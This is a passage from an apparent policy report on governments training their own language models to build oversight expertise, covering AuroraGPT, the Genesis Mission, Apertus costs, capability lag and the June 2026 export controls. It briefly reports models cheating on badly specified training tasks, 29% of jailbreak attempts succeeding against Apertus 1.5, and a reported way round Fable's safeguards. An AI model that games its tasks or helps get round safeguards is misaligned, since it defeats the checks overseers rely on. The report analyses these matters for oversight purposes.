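The team started from the design of Meta's Llama 3 and resized its inner layers to suit Aurora. Trained weights don't fit layers of a different size, so the team presumably trained the model from scratch. Indexing the 2 trillion tokens before each run took about an hour at first, and the team cut this to two minutes. Early runs also became unstable, and the team had to find out why.

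Some of this work provides knowledge close to what an overseer would need. *AuroraGPT* (Thakur, 2025), a set of slides from September, lists among the team's problems how to detect sudden jumps in the prediction error automatically and how to choose which saved copy of the model to restart from. People who have worked on these problems are well placed to judge a company's account of a failed training run.

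The project's data experiments may be even more relevant. The team plans to train models on ordinary web text with and without scientific papers and datasets, to measure how much the added material helps. An official who asks whether a company should have removed dangerous biology from its training data needs a similar comparison that measures the effect of removing material. Argonne's staff would know how to set it up, and they could probably judge which results from a 7-billion-parameter model would apply to a larger one.

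One of the project's eight working groups deals with evaluation, including safety. Its planned tests include WMDP, a set of questions about knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. But the group mostly wants to know whether a model would make a good scientific assistant. One test in Thakur's slides consists of 4,425 multiple-choice questions that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro generated from astronomy review articles. People checked 200 of them. The best models did so well that Thakur thought the test was probably no longer useful.

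In the group's largest exercise, on 28 February 2025, about 1,500 scientists in nine laboratories spent a day trying out models from OpenAI and Anthropic on problems from their own research. They brought more than 2,800 problems and assessed over 15,000 answers. No regulator could easily assemble so many specialists. The stated aims were to see how AI might speed up discovery and to help the companies improve their models, and OpenAI staff attended. Still, a government could use much the same method, without training its own model, to find out how well a new model answers questions about, say, enriching uranium.

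In September 2025 Argonne offered its staff about 30 models on its own computers, including four versions of AuroraGPT and models from Meta, Google, OpenAI and the Chinese company Alibaba. The AuroraGPT project was still running in 2026, and Argonne's *About AuroraGPT* still lists the eight groups. The project's published descriptions mention no finished model close to 400 billion parameters.

### Testing the machines

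Other experiments on the laboratories' computers have involved much larger models, but their main purpose was to test the computers. In 2023 researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee experimented with training very large language models on Frontier, then the world's fastest supercomputer. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora* (2026) describes a more recent experiment, for which Argonne provided access to Aurora. The largest model had 220 billion parameters, only some of which it uses for each token. Training kept around 90% of its efficiency when scaled from 384 processing units to 12,288, about a tenth of Aurora.

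Engineers learn a lot from a short run about dividing a model among thousands of chips and keeping them all busy. But it can't show them what happens over weeks of training, such as the larger Apertus model's weak response near the end of pretraining.

### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to use AI to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. The Energy Department runs the mission, which Horwath (2026) calls a $5 billion programme in *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission*. It began with $320 million for AI projects, mostly at the laboratories, including $30 million for an Argonne-led consortium on AI models, as Zhang (2025) reported in December 2025 in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*.

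Nearly all of the Genesis Mission is about using AI. By October 2026 it had 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). One will simulate a fusion device, another will help design enzymes, and a third will look for better ways to extract rare-earth elements. Some of the projects will train specialised scientific models that have little in common with a chatbot, though the department now calls the AI in these projects "Super Intelligence". Los Alamos and Sandia, two of the nuclear weapons laboratories, lead 13 projects in areas such as fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals.

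The mission also has a large language model, Genesis-Science-1, which the Department of Energy and the company Arcee announced in July 2026. It is meant to be in the trillion-parameter class. The department's *About Genesis-Science-1* says the model will learn from copies of real research projects, including old Fortran code, contradictory logs and simulations that stopped halfway. The laboratories want the weights so that they can keep one version for years, adapt it and run it on their own machines.

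Arcee is doing the training, however. Arcee's *Genesis-Science-1* (2026) says that the company has found the computing power, will carry out pretraining and post-training, and will base the model on the next generation of its Trinity series. The laboratories' scientists will choose problems, supply data and check the results. Arcee planned to release the weights and a technical report before the end of 2026, but neither appeared to have been released by early December.

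The scientists will learn something about post-training from this. The Department of Energy (2026) invited laboratories, universities and companies to help with data, fine-tuning and tests. Participants can write reinforcement learning tasks and the programs that check whether the model has succeeded. Somebody who has watched a model cheat on a badly written task will read a company's account of its training more critically. But Arcee's engineers will decide how to mix the data and what to do when a training run goes wrong, so most of that experience will stay with a company, as in South Korea.

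The department has also chosen Reflection AI to provide models for its laboratories. Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026) quotes Reflection's chief executive, Misha Laskin, who compares doing science on a closed model to doing rocket science without being allowed to take the rocket apart. The comparison applies at least as well to oversight. At the time of the deal in May 2026, Reflection had not yet released a frontier open-weight model, but it planned to do so later that year. The laboratories will be able to examine the internals of Reflection's models, but not those of the closed models that an overseer worries about most.

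### Science or safety?

The stated purpose of both AuroraGPT and Genesis-Science-1 is to help scientists. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) lists energy, discovery science and national security as its target areas for breakthroughs, but not AI safety. Under the rules for Genesis-Science-1, people must approve any decision that involves safety, security or publication, and the model will not get general access to the department's systems. These precautions are sensible ways to control one model in use, but they are not research into the risks of frontier AI.

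The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, is the federal body that evaluates companies' models. In November 2024 its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, set up a taskforce with the Energy Department, some of its laboratories and other agencies to test models for national security risks. The laboratories can contribute to oversight through such a taskforce, mainly because their staff understand nuclear, chemical and biological dangers. They had this knowledge long before Argonne began training language models. The published plans for AuroraGPT and Genesis-Science-1 include no role for CAISI and no proposal that people who worked on the training later help it.

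### The Vanderbilt proposal

*The National Security Case for Public AI* (Sitaraman and Pascal, 2024) made a much more ambitious proposal two years before Genesis-Science-1. Ganesh Sitaraman, a law professor who directs the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, and Alex Pascal, a former White House official, propose that the government own and run its own data centres, train its own models and hire many more AI specialists. They would also regulate the private industry like a public utility. For example, a company that sells computing power might not be allowed to develop models too, and would have to serve all its customers on equal terms.

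Unlike most advocates of public AI, Sitaraman and Pascal make expertise one of their main arguments. They think decades of outsourcing have left agencies unable to judge what they buy, and that people who build AI for the government could also evaluate companies' products more accurately, so the government would waste less money on bad contracts. This is an argument for learning by building, but it is about purchasing rather than oversight. A buyer has to know whether a product works and is worth the price, whereas an overseer may also have to judge whether a company should have trained the model differently.

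Sitaraman and Pascal's argument is more relevant to oversight when they discuss catastrophic risks. They argue that companies invest too little in safety research because everyone benefits from it and no single company can capture the profit. If the risks are serious, they say, the government should be at the forefront of this research, so public employees and independent researchers need to be able to build and test frontier models. They also want public employees to be the first to encounter a dangerously capable model. These employees would work in a classified facility, have no commercial reason to rush a release, and answer to elected officials.

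This argument is stronger than the one about contracts, because some safety research does require control over training. But that research doesn't necessarily require a frontier model. The Swiss team studied memorisation by planting passages in the training data of a model that was well behind the best. Sitaraman and Pascal would need to show which questions researchers can answer only with a frontier model, but they don't try to.

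Sitaraman and Pascal were already dissatisfied with the Energy Department's plans in 2024. The department wanted $455 million for an initiative called FASST, which would have used the laboratories' data, staff and supercomputers for science, national security and expertise in AI safety. They thought this was a step in the right direction, but they doubted that the money was enough and objected that the department would apparently still rely on private data centres and partners. They would presumably say the same of the Genesis Mission, and would have more reason to.

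### Lockwood's critique

In *A critique of the call for public AI*, Glenn Lockwood went through their paper almost line by line. He had worked at a supercomputing centre run by one of the laboratories before moving to Microsoft, so he knew both sides, but his employer had an interest in the outcome. He stressed that the views were his own and that he was not an expert in AI or policy.

Lockwood was most annoyed by the idea that the government could get experts by spending more on them. Sitaraman and Pascal had written of "more affordable mission-driven staff", and he replied that no such people exist in AI. Pay is an obvious difficulty, but he thinks good engineers also leave because agencies decide slowly and by consensus, and because managers can do little about a colleague who has stopped working. If the government trains people itself, they will notice how much companies want them. He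 expects more talent to leave government than to join it until agencies offer competitive pay, a clear mission and a culture that supports the best performers.

Lockwood's second complaint was that Sitaraman and Pascal had misunderstood how the laboratories work. Outside organisations run them under contract (UT-Battelle manages Oak Ridge, for example), and companies such as IBM and HPE build their supercomputers. Much of the software for training models is open source, and companies, universities and governments develop it together. Lockwood regards this arrangement as a success. He doesn't believe the public sector could replicate everything the AI industry has built, and he calls competing with the largest companies to train frontier models for safety research "not tractable, full stop". Because frontier models will be proprietary, he thinks the government can make them safer only by working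 with the companies that own them.

He also questions whether the laboratories' machines are reliable enough. He would love to see one of them train a trillion-parameter model to the end, not just for the few steps needed to write a paper. When Congress fails to pass a budget, a public data centre might stand idle for weeks. He thinks the government's record with nuclear weapons and other dangerous things proves little about how it compares with private companies, because they mostly aren't allowed to compete there. He believes the companies that train frontier models guard them at least as well as the government guards its classified data centres.

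The Genesis Mission has so far supported his view on partnership. The laboratories' first trillion-parameter-class open model depends on Arcee for computing power and training. Two new department supercomputers, Solstice and Equinox, come from partnerships with NVIDIA and Oracle's cloud business. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the contributors to the mission's consortium. The free tools are convenient for scientists, but accepting them is awkward for oversight because the department's experts may have to help judge the companies that provide them.

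### What the laboratories keep

Lockwood's objections are much weaker against a smaller programme meant to teach people, which would not have to compete with OpenAI. Argonne's staff had to deal with unstable runs, slow data and unfamiliar chips when training AuroraGPT-7B-2T, even though it used less than 1% of the computing power that the EU treats as a sign of a frontier model. A shutdown that delayed the next experiment by a month would be inconvenient, but people would still learn from the programme.

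The laboratories also seem better at keeping people than Lockwood's account of government suggests. He credits them and their contractors with decades of success in building first-of-a-kind supercomputers, which they could not have managed if every good engineer had left. Contractors run the laboratories, so the staff are not ordinary civil servants, and Lockwood recalls that his employer kept paying him during one shutdown. This does not show that Argonne can keep someone an AI company badly wants, and Argonne has published no figures on how many of the AuroraGPT team have stayed.

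When staff leave, some of their work remains. Argonne keeps its adapted training software in a public repository, and it plans to save intermediate copies of each model and records of how the prediction error changed. A new employee can use these to try to work out why a run went wrong before reading the explanation. The laboratory also has its own tests and a service on which staff can examine open-weight models without sending anything to a company. Similar records from Genesis-Science-1 would be more valuable because that run should be far larger, but Arcee has promised only the weights, a technical report and demonstrations. The department could also ask for the training logs.

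In a separate collection of notes, Lockwood advises the government to plan for staff turnover instead of trying to prevent it. The laboratories already do this when they hire young researchers for a few years to prepare software for a new supercomputer. The advice suits oversight, perhaps better than he intended. He also recommends sabbaticals and joint appointments. He thinks it is too late for the government to lead in AI, but he lists trustworthiness, safety and security among the areas where it has an interest of its own.

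A joint appointment between Argonne and CAISI would be an inexpensive way to act on this advice. Someone might spend half the week on training runs and the other half on companies' models, giving CAISI a colleague with firsthand experience of training problems such as loss spikes. The government would not need a trillion-parameter model or a new laboratory. But it would have to decide that helping overseers is part of AuroraGPT's purpose, which so far has been stated as science.

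## What would it cost, and how far behind would the model be?

A government could afford to repeat the Swiss project. The computing for Apertus's main training run would cost about $12 million at a common rental price, and experiments and staff would bring the total to between $17 million and $57 million. The model would probably trail the best ones by about two years, and that lag may matter more now than when the Swiss team started. Much of what a team learns from such a model would still apply to the newest ones, but the team would get little practice in the kinds of training that have recently set the leading companies apart.

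### The price of the final run

Lu and colleagues collected training figures from developers' technical reports. The table compares Apertus with DeepSeek V3, Olmo 3.1 (a later version of the fully open American model), and two bigger models from large companies.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Chip-hours | Cost of computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 | 32 billion | 6.1 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 | 1.38 million | $2.75 million |
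| DeepSeek V3 | 671 billion (37 billion used per token) | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 2.79 million | $5.576 million |
| Apertus 70B | 70 billion | about 15 trillion | 6.7 × 10^24 | about 6 million | about $12 million (estimate) |
| Llama 3 405B (Meta, 2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | about 34 million (estimate) | about $67 million (estimate) |
| Gemini Ultra (Google, 2023) | not published | not published | not published | not published | almost $200 million |

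The costs for Olmo and DeepSeek both work out at $2 for each hour that one chip runs. Lu and colleagues give no cost for Apertus, but the same rate gives one:

6 million chip-hours × $2 = $12 million

Switzerland did not pay this bill, because it already owned the Alps supercomputer. It paid in computing time that other scientists could have used.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues put the training compute of Apertus at 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly more than the 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP that the usual approximation gives. By their figure, each chip did about 1.1 × 10^18 operations an hour. The Llama estimate in the table assumes the same speed and price.

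The leading companies seldom publish the compute or cost of their newest models, so any comparison with the frontier of late 2026 is hypothetical. At the speed of the Swiss training run and $2 per GPU-hour, a run of 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold for its stricter duties, would cost about $18 million. A run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $180 million, and one of 10^27 about $1.8 billion. According to Klyman and colleagues, Google used almost $200 million worth of computing to develop Gemini Ultra in 2023. That is more than 16 times the cost of Apertus's final run.

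The price depends mostly on how close to the frontier the government wants its model to be. A rich country could easily afford $18 million to train experts, but it would need a reason beyond that to spend $1.8 billion.

### What the published figures leave out

Lu and colleagues warn that reported costs often cover only the final run. Even for that run, the Swiss figure of 6 million chip-hours is too low. Hernández-Cano and colleagues say it leaves out the time spent loading the model, the slow early stretches, the failures and the downtime. They estimate that a team with a working setup would realistically need about 90 days on 4,096 chips:

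4,096 chips × 24 hours × 90 days ≈ 8.8 million chip-hours

At $2 an hour that is about $18 million, half as much again as the simple estimate.

Epoch AI estimates that experiments before the final run raise the total to between 1.2 and 4 times the cost of the final run alone. For the original final run of 6 million chip-hours, the total would be roughly $14 million to $48 million. The range is wide partly because a team that copies a proven recipe can skip many experiments. But a government that wants its staff to learn shouldn't skip too many, because people learn why a recipe works by comparing small models.

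The second version of Apertus, released in October 2026, provides a rough check. Its developers trained the two existing models further, on 2 trillion more tokens for the larger and 4 trillion for the smaller, so that they could also understand images and sound. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, report about 2 million chip-hours in the logged production runs, but the supercomputing centre allocated 9 million to the whole project. The difference includes post-training, evaluation and small experiments. An official who budgeted from the logged runs alone would have set aside about $4 million, while the full allocation was worth $18 million.

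A project like this also takes longer than the main run. According to *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026), the core of the first Apertus campaign lasted about eight months. A storm interrupted the lake-water cooling, and other scientists needed the Alps computer for work connected with a supercomputing prize. During the second campaign, another project took over the whole computer for about two weeks, and the Apertus team trained at night and at weekends.

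Lu and colleagues suggest that a government can roughly estimate its budget from the market value of companies that have built the kind of model it wants. They concede that these valuations reflect much more than the model. The figures may be a useful shock to a country that hopes to compete, but they are a poor guide for a project meant to train officials. Investors value a company for the customers and profits they expect it to have, and a training project needs neither.

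### People, pay and coding agents

Xu and colleagues list 23 people on the core team for Apertus 1.5, three leaders and more than 90 other contributors, many of whom presumably worked on it only part of the time. A year's pay for the core team and leaders would have come to about $2.9 million at $113,000 each, the average salary of an American computer science professor. Klyman and colleagues put the total pay of AI research scientists at companies such as Meta at $335,000 in 2024, which would bring the total to about $8.7 million. Adding these sums to the cost of computing gives the range of $17 million to $57 million. For comparison, Britain's AI Security Institute had a budget of about $80 million a year when it started.

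Salaries would therefore cost less than computing, even at company rates. The company figure is two years old, though, and does not reflect what the few people every laboratory wants are paid. A public project would probably do without most of them, as the Swiss project did, and rely on doctoral students and engineers who want the experience.

The drawback is that such people move on. Of the first ten authors listed on the original Apertus report, only five are listed as contributors to version 1.5, released 13 months later. Some of the others may have finished their degrees. Such turnover is normal and even desirable at a university, but a government that wanted to keep these people's knowledge would have to offer them another job, preferably in oversight.

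The author lists also leave out some of the people who helped. When the first Apertus runs slowed down unpredictably, engineers from the supercomputing centre traced one cause with staff from the companies that supplied the machine. People from NVIDIA and HPE are among the co-authors of the paper by Coles and colleagues. A government that rented chips from a cloud company would get some of this support with the contract, but its own staff would see less of such problems.

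AI coding agents may reduce the number of people needed. In early 2025, AI tools slowed down experienced open-source developers, but the *February 2026 progress report* (2026) from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, says newer data suggest that recent models speed developers up materially. Hugging Face's estimate that two or three people could pretrain a model like Llama 3 looks more realistic if each can hand routine programming to an agent.

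The team could accept some of this help and still understand AI just as well. To prepare for reinforcement learning, for example, the Swiss engineers had to find versions of several fast-changing programs that worked together, and each attempt to package them took eight to ten hours. Most regulators could skip that work without being worse off.

People acquire most of their tacit knowledge by working out why a run has failed. If an agent reads the logs, finds the fault and restarts the run overnight, the government gets its model sooner, but its staff learn little about diagnosing failures. A programme meant to teach people should probably let them work out the cause first and then use the agent to check their answer. That would make it slower and more expensive than a project meant only to produce a model.

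On the other hand, the companies are automating their own work too. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, thinks one of the main things to watch in 2027 is how much AI contributes to developing new models. An overseer may soon need to judge whether a company's staff still understand a training run that agents mostly carried out. Someone who has supervised agents through a run of their own and caught their mistakes would be better prepared for that than someone who did everything by hand.

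### How far public models trail

In December 2025 the AI Security Institute estimated from other organisations' data that the best open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) cites independent assessments from mid-2026 that placed the leading Chinese systems about three to eight months behind the strongest closed American ones.

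Both estimates mainly concern models made by well-funded companies, and public models are much further behind. Xu and colleagues tested how well Apertus 1.5 picks the right software tool for a request and fills in the details. The larger version scored 70.1%, just below the 71.6% for Meta's Llama 3.3 of the same size. Meta released Llama 3.3 in December 2024, 22 months earlier, and it was not the best model even then. A Chinese Qwen model with only 9 billion parameters scored 69.1%.

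This was only one test, and it was easy because each task took a single exchange. Apertus does better in other respects, especially in languages that companies neglect. But Japan's LLM-jp-4 seems to lag by a similar amount. It only narrowly beat the two-year-old GPT-4o, and did so in Japanese, where a national model should have an advantage. Two years is therefore a reasonable guess for how far the best public models lag, and the gap is probably wider for demanding work.

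More computing power alone would not close it. Alibaba trained the largest Qwen3 model on 36 trillion tokens and it uses 22 billion parameters for each of them:

6 × 22 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about 30% less than Apertus took. Yet the Swiss team used a Qwen3 model of this size to check the quality of some of the safety examples for Apertus 1.5. It also used other models, again mostly Chinese, to write many of the worked solutions that taught Apertus to reason.

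The Swiss model is behind partly because its team chose to train only on openly available data and to leave out text whose owners objected. Alibaba also had a more efficient design and more experience. A government that followed the same rules as the Swiss team would probably stay behind even if it spent as much as a company. For teaching purposes, though, it is useful for a team to know exactly why its model is worse than Alibaba's.

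### Why a month of lag may now mean more

A lag in months says little unless one knows how fast the leaders are moving. One way to measure this is pretraining loss, the prediction error of a pretrained model on text that it has not seen. For each token, one takes the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is the average over all N tokens:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p

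A perfect predictor would score zero. Researchers sometimes report perplexity instead, which is the same measure before taking the logarithm.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same unseen material from OpenAI's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed it for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

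Suppose a public model always matches what OpenAI had two years earlier. In February 2026 it would have trailed by 2 × 0.022, or 0.044. By November the two-year gap would have covered 15 months at the old pace and nine at the new one:

(15/12 × 0.022) + (9/12 × 0.156) ≈ 0.145

The public team's model would be more than three times as far behind, even though the team had kept up its own pace. By then, even a company only eight months behind would have trailed by about 0.10, more than twice the gap that a two-year lag produced in February.

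These numbers describe one company's models on one kind of text, and the change of pace may not last. gw (2026), a user of the online forum LessWrong, argues in *gw's Shortform* that Cotra and Denain should have considered a more ordinary explanation. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, and when it solved the problem in early 2026, it could apply all the research accumulated in that time at once. If so, the steep part of the curve partly reflects OpenAI catching up to where it would otherwise have been, and other companies may not show the same jump.

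Broader measures also don't match the loss data. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a METR research note of 5 December about two indices that combine many ability tests. Neither index shows the break in trend that appears in OpenAI's loss. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use the extra text they can write while working on an answer.

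But progress on some measures of ability had sped up before this. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it examined, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect most of that acceleration. Lorica gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models with roughly the same pretraining loss but scores of 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

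A month of lag therefore probably matters more than it used to, but perhaps much less than seven times more. So a government can't plan to be, say, one year behind. It controls its own schedule and budget, but the gap also depends on what companies discover after its training run has begun.

### What carries over from an older model

Frontier models in 2026 still started with a huge collection of text and a long pretraining run, so much of what a public team learns about these steps should apply to them too. Data handling is the clearest case. Before post-training Apertus 1.5, the Swiss team searched its training examples for leaked questions from 595 tests. The search flagged 9,114 examples in one multilingual collection. The team read 100 of them and estimated that about 71% of all those flagged were translated test questions. In another collection, nearly all the flagged examples were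 harmless.

An official who had done this would know to ask a company whether it had searched for translated questions and whether anyone had read the results. Both questions apply to models of any size. Before training began, the same team also found a bug that had deleted an entire dataset because of a single flagged example. The team could have truthfully described this mistake as "we removed contaminated data."

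The new Apertus models also sometimes claim that another developer made them, which the first ones did not do. The team had checked its post-training data for text that would teach the models this and found none. It suspects that they learned it from text written by other models, either on the web or in the borrowed reasoning examples. Companies that train on model-written text may have the same problem with more important traits. A regulator would benefit from having staff who have seen how a model can acquire an unwanted trait from data that looks clean.

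Experience with training failures carries over less neatly. Many of the faults that Coles and colleagues describe belonged to one kind of chip or network, and suppliers have since fixed several of them. What lasts is a sense of how failures change with scale. In the reinforcement learning software, for example, two programs on the same machine occasionally tried to use the same connection. The chance of this was about 0.6% in small trials. If that is the risk for each machine, the chance of at least one collision among 256 machines is:

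1 − 0.994^256 ≈ 0.79

This is very close to the 78% that the engineers reported. Nobody would worry about the fault in a small trial, but in a large run it would stop the work most of the time. Someone who has dealt with such a fault is less likely to believe a company that says a safeguard will work in a large test because it worked in a small one.

There is some evidence that this kind of experience builds up. Xu and colleagues report that two problems in the second campaign closely resembled ones from the first, and that the earlier investigation helped the engineers solve them faster. The supercomputing centre had also turned part of what it learned into a tool that checks every machine before a run starts, so that knowledge should remain when people leave.

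Knowledge of basic scaling also applies to frontier models. The Swiss engineers know how much speed a run loses as it spreads over more chips, and how far actual speed falls below the advertised speed. Over the larger model's second campaign, restarts, saving checkpoints and stalls cut the effective speed by about 30%. A regulator could use such figures to check a company's hardware-based estimate of its training compute.

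This knowledge may soon become more valuable. Pachocki has proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, and stop at each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing his company's loss curve and weighing the idea. If governments ever had to check such limits, someone would have to confirm that the test text was unseen and that the companies had calculated the loss in the same way. The second check is difficult because models split text into different tokens, so their average losses per token aren't comparable. People who have pretrained even a small model deal with these questions all the time.

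### What may not carry over

Kaplan points out that loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage. A limit on loss would therefore give companies a reason to improve their models more through that stage. Officials who understood only pretraining would be monitoring the wrong stage.

The Swiss team has done some reinforcement learning. During the first campaign, the team found the software immature and had to repair parts of it. By the second, their system produced practice answers with the Swiss model nearly as fast as with comparable open models. They now know a good deal about keeping such a run going, but they excluded tasks that use software tools, so the model practised mostly on problems whose answers a program could check. Outsiders can't easily tell whether these lessons apply to the much larger and more varied training inside a frontier company.

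The gap is bigger on long agent tasks. According to the AI Security Institute, by mid-2025 the best models could complete more than 40% of its software tasks that would take a person at least an hour, up from less than 5% in late 2023. Apertus 1.5 cannot combine step-by-step reasoning with tool use, because its training contained no examples of both together. Xu and colleagues say they did not design its post-training for agents, and they did not test it on tasks that need several rounds of tool use. So the team has had little chance to see how a model behaves when it works on its own for hours, such as whether it finds a way to cheat or how its behaviour changes when it gets stuck.

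Safety work also differs between weaker models and frontier ones. In tests of the larger Apertus 1.5, about 29% of attempts to get help with something harmful succeeded. Xu and colleagues write that the main protection against misuse is that their models are not capable enough to be very dangerous. This is reasonable for an open-weight model, since anyone can train the refusals away. A frontier company can't rely on limited capability, and the hardest question for an overseer is whether the company's other protections are good enough. Building a weaker model gives people very little practice at judging those protections.

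Finally, a public team cannot learn companies' secret methods by training its own model. Pachocki writes that OpenAI hesitated to publish even its loss curve, because competitors can see from it where the company stands. The curve shows that something changed in early 2026, but not which discoveries or decisions caused it.

The lag therefore matters much less for questions about data and pretraining than for questions about agents and reinforcement learning. To study agents and reinforcement learning, a team could post-train a recent open-weight model, which would be months behind the frontier instead of years.

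## Would the programme turn into competition over capability?

A government could start training a model so that its officials learn how training works, and a few years later be trying to catch up with OpenAI. This mission drift would make the programme far more expensive, and the people who were going to help with oversight would spend their time improving the model.

The risk depends largely on how a government measures success. South Korea measured its national models against the best American ones, and within 16 months it was planning a second programme with about ten times the money. Singapore's team decided it did not need to compete with the frontier and kept adapting other developers' models.

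### How the aim could shift

Suppose a government pays about $50 million for a model like Apertus, only so that its staff can learn from building it. The model comes out roughly two years behind the best ones. The staff expected this, and it does them little harm. But a minister has to present the model to people who use a much better chatbot every day, and some of them will ask why the state paid for a worse one. It is easier to promise a better next version than to explain that the model was only meant to help staff learn.

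The need to defend the programme's budget adds to the pressure to compete. If the programme works, regulators will ask companies better questions or see through bad excuses, but hardly anyone will notice. Benchmark scores are public and easy to compare from year to year, so managers will tend to use them to justify their funding. They then have a reason to cut the work that teaches staff the most, such as training two small models that differ only in their data, because it doesn't raise the score. Training on answers written by a stronger model can raise the score a lot, but the team learns less about where the new ability came from.

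The engineers probably won't object to competing over capability. People who join a public team because they want to train models will often want to train bigger ones, and their next employer will judge them partly by the models they worked on. This is a guess about their motives, however, and the Swiss and Japanese projects have found plenty of people willing to work on models far behind the frontier.

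If the model becomes good enough, the armed forces and intelligence agencies may want it too. If they do, they will need it kept up to date and won't want rivals to know how it works, so they will favour a bigger budget and less publication. This could lead the programme away from oversight without anyone deciding to give up on it. In South Korea's national contest, SK Telecom supplied one of its models for defence use, and Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026) lists this among the team's strengths in the second round.

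A programme can also be competitive from the start. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence, by which it meant systems that match or beat people at every kind of mental task. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that this was the first of the commission's 32 recommendations. Few proposals would have taught the government more about frontier training. But its own staff would have been building the systems that most worry an overseer, and racing leaves little time to check their work or anyone else's.

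A programme can also drift from pursuing capability towards safety. Britain's taskforce began with a promise of sovereign capability and became a safety institute within seven months.

### The June 2026 export controls

In 2026 governments outside the United States learned that they could suddenly lose access to the best models. Anthropic had already limited Mythos to selected organisations because it was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. The US Commerce Department intervened on 12 June, just after the general release of Fable 5, a related model with stronger safeguards.

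Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the order barred all foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. A US company had reportedly warned senior officials that researchers had found a way round the safeguards, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic replied that the method amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model had found a few minor, already known weaknesses that other public models could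 also find.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down. To settle the matter, testers had to try the method on several models and see whether Fable gave an attacker anything new. Having trained a model would have helped them only a little. Anthropic says that its own staff, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private firms had already spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch without finding a method that worked universally.

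On 26 June the Commerce Department let certain trusted partners use Mythos again. At the government's request, OpenAI also restricted its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Four days later the department lifted the controls on both Anthropic models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes a post in which Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, referred to a new evaluation of the risk that the models would fall into the wrong hands.

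The controls lasted 18 days, but the legal theory behind them worried foreign governments for longer. Mayer Brown explains that the department had never treated a model itself as controlled technology. It also counted using a model over the internet as an export, although it had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely was not an export. Congress was still considering a bill that would give it this power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. If the department's reading of the law is right, it could cut off any foreign user of any American model by sending a letter.

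In response, Australia's defence minister, Richard Marles, told a conference that his country should "build some agency" in AI. Britain reportedly lobbied for a list of trusted countries that would keep their access, and leaders raised the matter on the sidelines of the G7 summit. In 2023 Blair and Hague had worried that Britain's government did not understand frontier models well enough to regulate them, but three years later the pressing concern was whether Britain would be able to use them.

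This change had already begun when the June order sped it up. South Korea's science ministry had reportedly sent the finance authorities a draft budget for a frontier model on 29 May, two weeks before the order. That date comes from an opposition lawmaker's question in parliament, as Seo (2026) reports in *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"*.

A model has to be good to replace a foreign one, but not to teach officials. A government that starts to worry about access to foreign models while training a modest one of its own therefore has a respectable new reason to make it bigger.

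### Build a fallback or bargain for access?

*Against Comparative Advantage* makes the strongest case that middle powers such as Germany and Japan should build large models. Its author was a member of Britain's Foundation Model Taskforce and recalls that the team decided BritGPT was not a good use of taxpayers' money. The essay is partly an argument against that decision, though the author still sympathises with it.

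The title refers to South Korean steel. In 1969 the World Bank advised against a big steelworks there because the country had no iron ore, little domestic demand and a strong competitor in Japan. By 1981 the bank was calling the company that built it the most efficient steel producer in the world. The author argues that countries can create an advantage and should not assume their current weaknesses are permanent.

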